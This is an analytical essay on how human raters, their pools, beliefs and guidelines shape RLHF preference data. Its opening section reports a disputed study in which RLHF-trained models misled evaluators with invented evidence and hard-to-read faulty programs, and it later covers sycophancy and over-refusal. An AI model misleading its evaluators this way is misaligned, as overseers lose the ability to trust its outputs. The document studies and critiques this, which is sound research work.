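Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork evaluated the question answering, and 10 students with programming experience evaluated the programs. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| Training | Increase in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
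|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. On questions with the task-specific reward, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true answers instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people much less often.

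These results need a serious qualification. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They fixed the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claim. In a longer version, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, they call their evidence "not comprehensive" and say they don't find the original experiments very informative about standard RLHF.

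The re-run covered only one of the three settings, so it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF never teaches models to mislead people. But Wen and colleagues' figures can't support the claim that it does, and anyone who cites the increases should mention the bugs. Even before RLHF, evaluators accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs. Those figures are probably safer to cite because they don't depend on the disputed training step.

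### Beliefs about what the model can do

A rater's choice can also depend on what she expects the model to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but the inland road is better for one that sometimes swerves, even if the recorded trip along the cliff went well. A rater who overestimates the car's driving ability will choose the cliff road, and training will then teach a car that swerves to drive there.

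They tested the consequences with simulated raters in a simple grid world, where the agent made a fixed share of its moves at random. At three of four levels of randomness, training worked best when the rater's belief about that share was correct. At the fourth, where 10% of moves were random, training worked better when the rater wrongly assumed the agent was perfect.

An experiment tested whether beliefs affect real people's choices. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a control group watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each pair with a faster option and a more cautious one. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

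People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person is picked at random from each group, the probability that the one who saw the crashes is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that they are less cautious. The control group didn't differ significantly from either. The analysis used only answers participants gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect on less certain choices is unknown.

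Nobody in this study rated text, but something similar could happen with a chatbot. Two raters may both want the user to be safe, but one who thinks the model is usually right about drug doses may choose a precise answer, while one who has seen it make mistakes may choose advice to ask a pharmacist. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a system's known limits, or showing them its current behaviour as training proceeds. With a chatbot, that would mean updating raters' beliefs with each new version.

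### Experts, more time and assistance

Developers can try to reduce undetected errors by hiring better raters, or by giving raters more time or tools. The evidence that this would help is fairly good. When Hosking and colleagues checked the outputs carefully themselves, they found errors that ordinary raters had missed. They also suggest that precise instructions, more examples and training would partly reduce the influence of first impressions.

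Wen and colleagues' study doesn't refute this reply, because it didn't compare experts with novices or short inspections with long ones. It can look like contrary evidence because many of the people evaluating answers to questions were teachers, writers or editors, and the researchers paid them $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The programmers also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and still made more mistakes. But the passages for the questions averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which takes around a quarter of an hour to read, so nobody could check an answer properly in three minutes.

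The study assumes that longer inspection works, since groups of three to five people with no time limit produced its answer key. If each person reads for 15 minutes, a judgement of that quality takes 45 to 75 minutes of work instead of three minutes. That may be practical for a small test set, but hardly for a million comparisons.

Assistance might let raters check answers carefully with less effort. Sharma and colleagues kept raters off the internet to study people judging outside their expertise, so their results don't show how raters with a search engine would do. Researchers have also proposed having language models write critiques, generate test cases or debate each other in front of the rater. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most tests of such methods hadn't included the subtle, misleading errors that raters need help with.

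An experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests how much a better judge could reduce sycophancy. They had a model write 4,096 deliberately sycophantic answers to each misconception, then used different judges to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked an answer that failed to correct the misconception about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge that always picked a truthful answer if there was one.

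Giving raters more information doesn't help if they prefer the wrong thing. An LMArena voter who prefers a toxic answer to a refusal usually knows what he is choosing. In that case, the developer has to change the data. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena votes against refusals and trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% expected from guessing, with no measurable loss on other tests. This small change produced a large gain, but it overruled the voters, which a developer couldn't justify if it had given them the authority to decide whether the model should refuse.

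## How the make-up of the pool changes the data

Flippant jokes did well with LMArena's voters and badly with Anthropic's paid raters. The two groups also saw different outputs and worked under different instructions, so the contrast doesn't show that the difference in people caused it. To find out whether a pool can represent other people, researchers have to show different people the same outputs. They also have to decide what counts as representative, because a pool can leave a viewpoint out or include it in the wrong proportion.

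### Diverse pools and representative pools

A pool is diverse if it includes people with many standpoints, and representative if it includes them in the same proportions as a given population. Suppose a group makes up 2% of a country. A random sample of 100 raters will contain two of its members on average, and about 13% of such samples will contain none. A developer who wants to be sure of hearing from the group might recruit 20 of its members and 80 other people, which makes the pool more diverse but no longer representative.

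A few raters who notice a problem and can explain it may be enough to establish that an output contains a slur, or that its medical advice would endanger someone with a particular disability, whatever their share of the population. But an estimate of how many people would object depends heavily on the make-up of the pool. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the country, and 80% of its members find an output harmful, compared with 10% of everyone else. The true figure for the country is 11.4%, but a pool of 20 raters from the group and 80 others would give 24%. The developer can correct this by weighting the answers, as long as it recorded which raters belonged to the group.

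One reason to recruit extra members of a small group is the standpoint argument, which Sandra Harding and other feminist philosophers developed in the 1980s. People exposed to a harm tend to be better at noticing it, because they have had to learn to recognise it. A woman used to condescending mechanics may notice condescension in a chatbot's answer about brakes that a man would miss. In Coyne's terms, her judgement is evidence about a fact, so its weight depends on how reliable she is, not on how many people resemble her.

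Exposure to a harm could also make people quicker to see it where it isn't, or so used to it that they stop noticing. Only an independent check on the harm can show which has happened. Philosophers who defend the argument usually add that people reach a standpoint by reflecting on their situation, not automatically by belonging to a group. So the argument is a good reason to recruit people who know about a harm, and a weaker reason to fill demographic quotas.

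### Who is available to rate

A recruitment platform limits who can be in a pool before researchers choose anyone. Kirk and colleagues wanted a broad pool for PRISM and recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific in late 2023. Prolific could supply samples matched to census data on age, gender and ethnicity only for the UK and the US, and even those differed somewhat from recent census figures. Its other workers were concentrated in Europe and North America. The researchers therefore ran a separate study in each of the 33 countries where Prolific had more than one eligible worker, and set quotas to recruit similar numbers from each world region.

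The pool still skews White, Western and educated. Everyone in it speaks English, and in many countries English speakers are likely to be richer and better educated than other people there. Participants were also unusually familiar with language models for 2023, since 84% had already used one, directly or inside another product.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, also used Prolific and aimed for a balance of gender, age, ethnicity and politics among 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Gender was nearly balanced, with 50% women and 47% men. But 54% of participants were liberal or fairly liberal, only 19% were conservative or fairly conservative, and 4% were over 60. The researchers admitted only workers with approval ratings above 95%, then removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing quality checks. Rules like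 these keep out careless raters, but an approval rating also reflects how well a worker has pleased earlier clients.

Large companies are also limited by which raters are available. Google researchers collected judgements from 550 raters for *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026). As a result of this limit, the raters came mainly from the US and the UK.

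Money and translation can widen a pool of raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built the Community Alignment dataset with 3,603 raters from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Meta hired the raters through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They made about 233,000 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in each country. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling this subset representative because they didn't match it on education or region.

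### Differences between people, and outputs too alike to show them

PRISM's participants chose their own subjects, so Kirk and colleagues first checked whether different groups discussed different topics. They sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics; the other 30% fitted none. Gender, age, religion and birthplace had some effect on which topics people raised, but every topic attracted people from varied backgrounds. Asking participants to raise something controversial, or something that mattered to them, also had a significant effect on the topics they chose.

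In a survey before the conversations, participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their own values, giving this an average importance of 54 with a standard deviation of 26. That disagreement complicates any attempt to train a model on those values.

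Each prompt in PRISM has only one rater, which makes it harder to test for group differences. If older people give lower scores, it may be because they asked harder questions. Community Alignment avoids this problem for 2,582 prompts, each judged by at least ten people. Both datasets record which rater gave each label, but Anthropic's public data doesn't, so nobody can reweight it to match a population.

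Zhang and colleagues also ran a separate survey of 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the same five countries. For each of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help in talking to one's mother, participants chose among four answers. Three answers represented the two ends and the middle of a dimension of values, and the fourth was a model's default answer. About 70% of the prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

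People's choices varied widely within every country but hardly at all between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were about everyday matters, whereas the World Values Survey covers topics like God and abortion. If so, adding a country to a pool needn't add many new preferences about ordinary requests. The Indian sample may not be a good test, though. The researchers matched it to national figures, but half of its members took the survey in English, which far fewer than half of Indians speak.

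Some of the variation within countries may also be chance. Each participant saw 20 prompts, of which perhaps seven concerned each of the two dimensions. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the scores, leaving out choices of the default answer. If everyone had picked at random among the three scored answers, about a third of people would have averages below 0.35 or above 0.65. The averages would also cluster around the middle and look the same in every country, as the real ones did. This doesn't show that people chose at random. Comparing each person's average on half of the prompts with their average on the other half would show how much of the spread reflects real differences between people.

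The models' answers varied much less than the people's. Zhang and colleagues collected answers to the same prompts from 21 models, and in English nearly all of them leaned towards secular and self-expression values. They report that these answers match only 41% of human preferences, which is the share of people who scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest model scores.

Raters can't express a preference for a kind of answer they never see. When the researchers sampled four answers from one model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained one expressing survival values.

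To test how much this matters for training, the researchers took the prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose the answer that better fitted one of the four values, simulating a pool of raters who all shared that value. They then used these choices to steer two Llama models. When the answers were repeated samples from one model, or PRISM's original answers from 21 models, the steered models expressed the value barely more often than the unsteered ones. So if every rater in PRISM had been a committed traditionalist, training on their choices would have made little difference to how often the models expressed traditional values.

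The remedy was to tell one model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values". The share of sets containing a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the fine-tuned models beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both made the labels and judged the results, so these percentages partly reflect how it interprets each value, but the same was true of the failed attempts. Meta used this method to write the answers for Community Alignment.

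Telling a model to vary the values in its answers has a drawback, because the model then decides which differences raters judge. The off-topic mentions of sustainability that Community Alignment's raters disliked were probably a by-product of this instruction, since the model may bring up the environment even when the user didn't ask about it.

### Training on one group's labels

Ali and colleagues tested directly whether changing the raters changes the model. They used a collection of 1,761 outputs about gender, written by an old model without safety training that was sometimes instructed to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. Each participant rated five outputs drawn at random from this collection, using five-point scales for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. An output had about three raters on average, and in 85%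 of cases they didn't all give the same rating.

Some groups rated differently on average. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving an output a higher toxicity rating, which the abstract describes as rating outputs "18% less toxic". If a woman has a 50% chance of giving a higher rating, a comparable man has about a 45% chance for toxicity and a 44% chance for stereotypical bias. If White participants had a 50% chance of giving a higher rating, Black participants had a 59% chance for emotional awareness and a 61% chance for sensitivity. Conservatives had about a 56% chance on both, compared with 50% for liberals. People aged 51 to 60 rated outputs as less helpful than people under 31 did. Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any of the ratings.

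The researchers made 70 of these comparisons. Seven were significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce three or four. The differences by ethnicity and the difference in men's ratings of bias are too clear to dismiss as chance, but the political differences are less certain.

Women rated outputs about gender as more toxic and more stereotyped than men did, as the standpoint argument predicts. This doesn't show that the women were right, because the study had no measure of toxicity apart from the ratings. The women may have noticed something that the men missed, or the men may have had a higher threshold for calling something toxic.

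Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different groups' labels. They trained with direct preference optimisation and, when comparing two groups, used the same number of ratings from each. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and marked it as emotionally aware (1) or not (0). In further experiments they kept the pool fixed and varied the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement or the training algorithm. The table gives the difference between the two versions in each comparison, averaged over the seven models.

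| What varied | Comparison | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women's labels against men's | Toxicity lower by 0.035 |
| Politics | Liberals' labels against conservatives' | Emotional awareness higher by 0.049 |
| Ethnicity | White raters' labels against Black raters' | Emotional awareness higher by 0.046 |
| Rating scale | Five points against two | Toxicity lower by 0.044 |
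| Disagreement | All ratings against a majority vote | Toxicity lower by 0.084 |
| Disagreement | All ratings against unanimous cases only | Toxicity lower by 0.203 |
| Algorithm | Direct preference optimisation against GRPO | Toxicity lower by 0.139, emotional awareness higher by 0.055 |

Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the effect of replacing men's labels with women's. That replacement is also an extreme change, so a developer who moved from a pool of men to an evenly mixed one might expect about half the effect of a full replacement.

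The group effects were limited to the quality being rated. For instance, models trained on women's toxicity labels were about as emotionally aware as those trained on men's. The differences also can't come simply from one group rating more generously, because training uses only which of two outputs has the higher rating. Adding a point to every rating would change nothing unless some ratings hit the top of the scale. The groups must have ranked outputs differently, or with different amounts of noise.

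All seven models learned from the same people, so a consistent result across models doesn't show that another sample of men and women would produce it. The comparison by ethnicity also rests on only 138 Black participants and at most 690 of their ratings. Splitting one group at random and training a model on each half would show how large a difference arises by chance.

The other reason is that Ali and colleagues relied on GPT-4o-mini's scores when they concluded that White raters' labels produced more emotionally aware models. Two human experts checked 50 of the scores and agreed with 85% of them, but Black raters might have ranked the two sets of models the other way round. The same problem affects the paper's claim that inclusive methods also make models safer. In the gender experiment, the pool that produced the lowest toxicity scores contained only women.

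The researchers created the two-point ratings by converting the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones. The rating-scale experiment therefore measures what a developer loses by discarding detail, not how people would respond to a simpler question.

Training on every rating used 5,475 labels, while majority voting left one label for each of 1,761 outputs, and unanimous cases numbered only about 260. The gains from keeping disagreement may therefore come partly from having more data. Averaging the ratings is a fairer comparison with majority voting because it also leaves one label per output. It lowered toxicity by 0.229, compared with 0.158 for majority voting. But an average doesn't preserve a minority's view either. The gap more likely arises because three people using a five-point scale often give three different answers, and the researchers broke those ties at random. Majority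 voting did little better than keeping one rater's answer, which lowered toxicity by 0.146.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has a model generate several outputs for the same prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. The "group" is this set of outputs, not a group of people. Ali and colleagues describe GRPO's rewards as coming from human ratings, but it trains on new outputs that nobody has rated, so its poor results here are hard to interpret.

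### What a rater's group predicts

Groups can differ on average even when knowing a person's group barely helps predict that person's choice. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men prefer output A to output B. A sample of a thousand women and a thousand men would show the difference clearly. Someone who guesses A for everybody in that sample will be right about 55% of the time. Knowing each person's gender doesn't improve on this, because A is still the best guess for women, and either guess is right half the time for men. Gender accounts for only 1% of the variation in these choices.

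The ecological fallacy is inferring an individual's view from the average of their group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, looked for it in judgements of toxic text. They took a model that predicts how each rater will label a text and added components for the raters' demographic groups, which didn't significantly improve its predictions. This suggests that a developer who has someone's earlier labels gains little from knowing their age or gender. The groups may still label differently, because a model that has learned a person's habits has already learned whatever part of them comes from the group.

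PluriHarms provides similar evidence without that complication, since raters' backgrounds and traits explained far less of the variation in harm scores than the prompts did.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also found little difference between groups. Ten people judged each of 2,262 dilemmas, picking the better of two courses of action. In one dilemma, the manager of a team that fears layoffs can admit to being afraid or hide it. The researchers calculated how often each group chose the more empathetic, assertive, impulsive or emotionally controlled option. Men and women were within two percentage points of each other on all four traits, and English and American raters within four. The largest gap between sizeable groups was six points. Raters under 35 chose the empathetic option 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

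These averages cover hundreds of dilemmas, so they can hide disagreement on individual ones. If 80% of women and 20% of men chose the empathetic option in one dilemma, and the figures were reversed in the next, both groups would average 50%. The study therefore shows that no large group leaned much more towards empathy or impulsiveness overall, but not that men and women would have produced the same labels. It also had too few raters from outside the US and the UK to reveal much about other cultures.

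The make-up of a pool can still matter, because training depends on averages. In the example where 60% of women and 50% of men prefer A, suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often. At the ideal end point of training, with β at 0.1, a model trained on the women's labels would produce A 98% of the time, one trained on the men's labels 50% of the time, and one trained on equal numbers of both 88% of the time. The effects that Ali and colleagues measured were much smaller, partly because real training stops well short of that end point and groups that disagree about one pair of outputs may agree about most others.

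The weak link between demographics and ratings matters more for recruitment. Hiring equal numbers of men and women controls for one average difference but doesn't ensure a range of views, because people of the same gender disagree with one another almost as much as people in general do. Ali and colleagues found low agreement on toxicity within each group they compared, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44. To catch outputs that demean disabled people, a developer will probably find better raters by asking candidates what they know about disability and testing whether they notice problems that others have confirmed than by using a quota.

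## How instructions shape the judgements

Even when raters have the right knowledge, developers still have to tell them what to judge. The same person may label the same pair of responses differently under different instructions, so guidelines affect the data regardless of who the raters are.

### How guidelines act on a label

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT are old, but they are among the few that outsiders can read. In the excerpts that Ouyang and colleagues published, OpenAI defined its terms in ways that raters might not have guessed. A helpful answer had to address the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded, and couldn't assume that "football" meant the American game. It also couldn't be long or rambling, which works against any preference raters have for longer answers. To be "harmless", an answer had to avoid damage to property, the environment and institutions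 as well as harm to people. Under this definition, a plan to flood a council office with pointless complaints probably counts as harmful, though a rater might otherwise think it merely annoying.

OpenAI's ranking of its criteria depended on the task as well as the phase of the project. In a task on toxic text, where models had to continue a sentence politely, raters had to prefer the less toxic of two plausible continuations even if the other was slightly more plausible. The instructions for this task mistakenly gave two scales for plausibility. They introduced it as a score from 0 to 2, defined it on a scale from 1 to 7, and later gave 2 as the score of a plausible continuation. Ouyang and colleagues say they revised their instructions during the project, partly because some were confusing and partly because they better understood what they wanted to measure. Labels from different months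 may therefore follow different standards.

Worked examples can settle a type of case more firmly than a definition. OpenAI told raters that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should correct the premise, not reply that the matter is unclear. In an early project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers gave the vendor Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. They warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who supplied its training labels. Good results would show that the model satisfies those people, but not that their judgements capture what matters. Using new raters only partly solves this problem if they learn from the same examples.

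### Gold items

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a gold item needs a nearly certain answer and should look like any other item. If careful people would split evenly on a pair, a rater's answer can't show whether she thought about it or clicked at random.

They propose using a reward model to choose gold items, taking the pairs where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets they tested, the 10% of pairs the reward model was most certain about matched the human label over 90% of the time. They then recruited 90 people through Prolific and compared gold items chosen this way with obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Raters who got every gold item right were more accurate on the other items than raters who missed at least one, and the gap was larger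 with the reward model's items than with the obvious checks.

"Accurate" here means agreeing with the labels already in the dataset. In the experiment, people who matched those labels on clear cases also tended to match them on other cases. They may have done so because they are careful, or because they share the earlier raters' outlook.

Screening raters with contested questions can exclude careful raters. Suppose a developer removes anyone who misses any of ten gold items, which are test questions whose answers it has fixed in advance. A careful rater who agrees with the fixed answers 99% of the time on clear cases has a 90% chance of staying. If the items are contested and she agrees 80% of the time, her chance falls to 11%. The remaining raters will agree with one another more, but mainly because the developer has removed people who disagree with it. Raters who fear having their work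 rejected may also start giving the answers they think the developer wants.

When raters earn a bonus for passing, adding gold items helps less than it would if their effort stayed fixed. In the model that Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse, raters reduce their effort until they are only just likely to pass. Even under the best bonus scheme, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items. Going from 25 items to 100 divides the variance by about 2.4. With fixed effort, the variance would shrink exponentially.

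### Applying a standard or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of instructing raters. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply a single standard written by the developer, whether or not they agree with it. In descriptive annotation, they give their own views.

A prescriptive label is evidence of what the standard implies for a particular case. If raters disagree, either somebody has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the developer should fix the problem. A descriptive label is evidence of what one rater believes, and enough of these labels from a suitable sample of raters show how opinion is divided. Disagreement between descriptive labels may reflect a real difference of opinion or a rater's mistake, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which.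 A social media company therefore needs prescriptive labels to learn whether a post breaks its policy, and descriptive labels to learn whether the public supports that policy.

To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20. All three groups judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement between pairs of raters | Kappa |
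|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

If 17 raters judge a post one way and three judge it the other way, agreement is about 73%, close to the average in the descriptive group. With detailed guidelines, average agreement was higher than a 19 to 1 split would produce.

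The control group's raters were given a definition and a question about criteria, but they agreed with each other no more than people giving personal opinions did. The posts that divided raters also did not differ systematically between the two groups. The control raters had probably filled the gaps in the definition with their own views. A developer who gives raters a sentence each on "helpful" and "harmless" may think it is collecting prescriptive labels when it is mostly collecting opinions.

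Both 2022 pipelines mixed the two approaches. OpenAI fell back on raters' own wishes in borderline cases, while Anthropic gave graded examples to raters who were meant to interpret the terms themselves. Röttger and colleagues warn that such data neither capture a range of beliefs in an interpretable way nor reflect one belief consistently.

More recently, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used almost purely descriptive instructions. It asked people which answer they would prefer to receive, without suggesting that a more personalised answer was better. It still excluded 151 of 972 judgements for incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. When some of the raters later repeated the task, they preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons, so leaving out the developer's standard doesn't ensure that raters have a settled view of their own.

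### Asking about a feature or about a rule

The form of a question can change people's judgements even when the standard is fixed. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple codes, each with three prohibited features. The pet code for an apartment building, for example, excluded dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. The other codes covered clothing, school meals and comments on an online forum. The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each code and recruited people in the US and Canada through Mechanical Turk.

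For each item, 20 people who hadn't seen the rule answered whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a yes to any of them as a violation. Another 20 read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict. An item breaks the rule exactly when it has at least one of the features, so the two methods should give the same result.

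People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly than when they judged features. The difference averaged 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. It was statistically significant for 38% of the meals and 3.5% of the comments. Among meals that had divided the people judging features, it was significant for 63%.

Careless answers could explain part of this. If people wrongly mark an absent feature as present 5% of the time, three feature questions will produce a false violation 14% of the time, while one question about the rule will do so 5% of the time. Carelessness can't explain all of it, though, because people who hadn't seen the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often.

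Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations. The difference remained when people were told the purpose of the feature questions, such as finding out whether clothes were suitable for an office. Asking about compliance instead of violation had no significant effect, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They also chose items that arguably had at least one prohibited feature, so the difference would probably be smaller in a random sample.

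The difference carried over to trained models. Models that learned from answers about features predicted more violations than people found when they judged the rule directly. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when 20% to 40% of the training labels were corrupted. This comparison treats direct verdicts as correct, which makes sense if the aim is to reproduce how people enforce a rule. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people *should* establish the facts first and then apply the rule mechanically.

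Similarly, people rating a chatbot's answers might say that an answer contains medical advice more often than they would say that it breaks a rule against medical advice. If so, the same people could also give different verdicts under the wordings that Coyne matches to different roles. A developer who trains refusals on whether raters find an output offensive, rather than on whether they think the model should be able to produce it, may get a model that refuses more than the developer wanted.

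Balagopalan and colleagues' participants judged single items, and it isn't clear whether anyone has run the same test on people comparing chatbot answers. Ali and colleagues' experiment on rating scales doesn't settle this, because they converted existing ratings instead of asking raters a new question. *AIR* (2025) varied the guidelines for preference data, from none to detailed questions generated for each request, but its raters were language models.

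### The discretion that remains

No set of guidelines settles every case. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use "alignment discretion" for the latitude raters have in deciding which output is better by the developer's principles. They compare raters to judges, who also have to apply general principles to unforeseen cases. Legal systems can review and correct judges' decisions as precedents develop, but a rater's choice usually enters the training data without such review.

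One way to measure discretion is to check which of two outputs each principle favours, if either. The principles are in *consensus* if at least one favours an output and none favours the other, in *conflict* if they favour different outputs, and in *indifference* if none favours either. In one pair from Anthropic's data, a user with no work experience wants to invent some to get a job as a lawyer. The first reply offers to help fix the résumé, and the second asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims. Helpfulness favours the first reply and the common good favours the second, so the rater had to decide which principle mattered more, and chose the second reply.

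Writing more principles doesn't remove this discretion. A longer list will leave fewer cases of indifference but will probably create more conflicts. Narrower principles will conflict less often but apply to fewer pairs.

Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, using GPT-4o to decide which output each principle favoured. The principles conflicted on about 15% to 20% of pairs. The researchers measured *arbitrariness*, which is how often a rater chooses against a consensus of the principles, and *discrepancy*, which compares how two raters rank the principles when they conflict. For discrepancy, they fitted a priority score to each principle for each rater, much as chess ratings are fitted to game results, and calculated the share of principle pairs that the two raters ordered differently. Unrelated rankings would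 give a discrepancy of about 50%.

The table gives the results for HH-RLHF, with discrepancy measured from the human raters' ranking.

| Rater | Arbitrariness | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 14.3% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 20.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3 language model after RLHF | 67.3% | 71.2% |
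| Mistral language model after RLHF | 9.1% | 43.9% |

In PKU-SafeRLHF, human raters chose against the consensus 14.4% of the time. When principles conflicted in HH-RLHF, raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and the least to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, which isn't surprising in data about harmlessness. No principle took priority in every conflict.

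"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for the human result. HH-RLHF's raters had never seen these 21 principles, which Buyl and colleagues borrowed from a later project. A consensus can also depend on a single principle, since GPT-4o found each principle irrelevant or indecisive for more than half of the pairs. If the only difference GPT-4o identified was that one reply sounded less like professional advice, a rater's choice of the other reply for its humour would count as arbitrary. GPT-4o's arbitrariness was below 1%, but it was being compared with its own judgements.

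The reward models learned the raters' priorities fairly well. Training against the reward models brought neither language model closer to the human ranking, so Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not pass those priorities on. But they measured this by asking each language model which of two outputs was better, whereas RLHF had trained it to write outputs, so the results don't show how the models' own answers balance the principles. Llama-3 also disagreed with the consensus more often than random guessing would, which could mean that it handled the question badly rather than that it had unusual priorities.

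### Models that rate by written principles

When a model compares responses using written principles, as in Constitutional AI, and the developer publishes those principles, anyone can object to a particular one or point out an omission. The developer can also change a principle and relabel the whole dataset without retraining annotators.

However, publishing the principles doesn't show how much each one counts. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that its model considers one principle at a time. Suppose four principles concern harm and one concerns helpfulness, and the developer draws each equally often. When harm and helpfulness favour different outputs, the less harmful output will win 80% of the comparisons that use these principles, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4 in the Bradley–Terry model. If the developer merges the four harm principles into one, the list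 will express the same values, but the two outputs will win equally often and the gap will disappear.

The model also has to interpret the principles, and models differ. In the résumé example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the challenge and DeepSeek-V3 preferred the offer of help. Neither was shown the principles and both models are now old, so the example shows only that two models can start with different inclinations. Researchers preparing data for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, also found strong biases that varied between language models. A model's interpretation of "cruel" or "helpful" comes from its training, which may include earlier raters' labels, so human judgements can still influence the result but are harder to trace.

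### Consistency and independence

The case for detailed guidelines is strong when a developer wants a model to follow a policy. Such guidelines produced much higher agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, and they give critics a specific standard to challenge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that reward models did better on every benchmark when their training data were well structured, verified and based on clear rating rules. It doesn't attribute the improvement to the rules alone, and even trained raters following them found some pairs too ambiguous or subjective to judge with confidence. Accountability also requires developers to publish their guidelines, because private guidelines can make judgements more consistent but outsiders can't scrutinise them.

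Detailed guidelines also make labels weaker evidence of what raters value. Suppose 60 of 100 raters would prefer a mildly offensive joke to a polite refusal, but the guidelines rank harmlessness first and 95 of the 100 choose the refusal. In a Bradley–Terry model, the joke's reward would be 0.4 higher than the refusal's if fitted to the raters' own preferences, but 2.9 lower if fitted to their labels. The labels accurately record the policy, but they don't show that most of the raters preferred the joke.

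Some guidance helps raters understand the user but leaves the value judgement to them, such as a note that "football" may not mean the American game. Telling raters to rank truthfulness above helpfulness makes part of that judgement for them. A definition can do both. Including damage to institutions under "harm" explains how the developer uses the word, but it also determines which outputs count against a model.

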